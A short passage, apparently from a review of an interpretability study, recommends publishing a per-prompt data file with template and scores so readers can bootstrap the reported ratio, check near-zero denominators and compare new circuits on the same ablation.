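The most useful addition is a data file with one row per prompt, containing the template and the scores X, Y and B. For an experiment with 3,000 prompts, this is a small spreadsheet. Readers could use it to bootstrap the ratio, calculate the median and the average absolute error, and find prompts with denominators close to zero. Researchers who later test a new circuit on the same prompts with the same ablation could also make a paired comparison without rerunning the old circuit.
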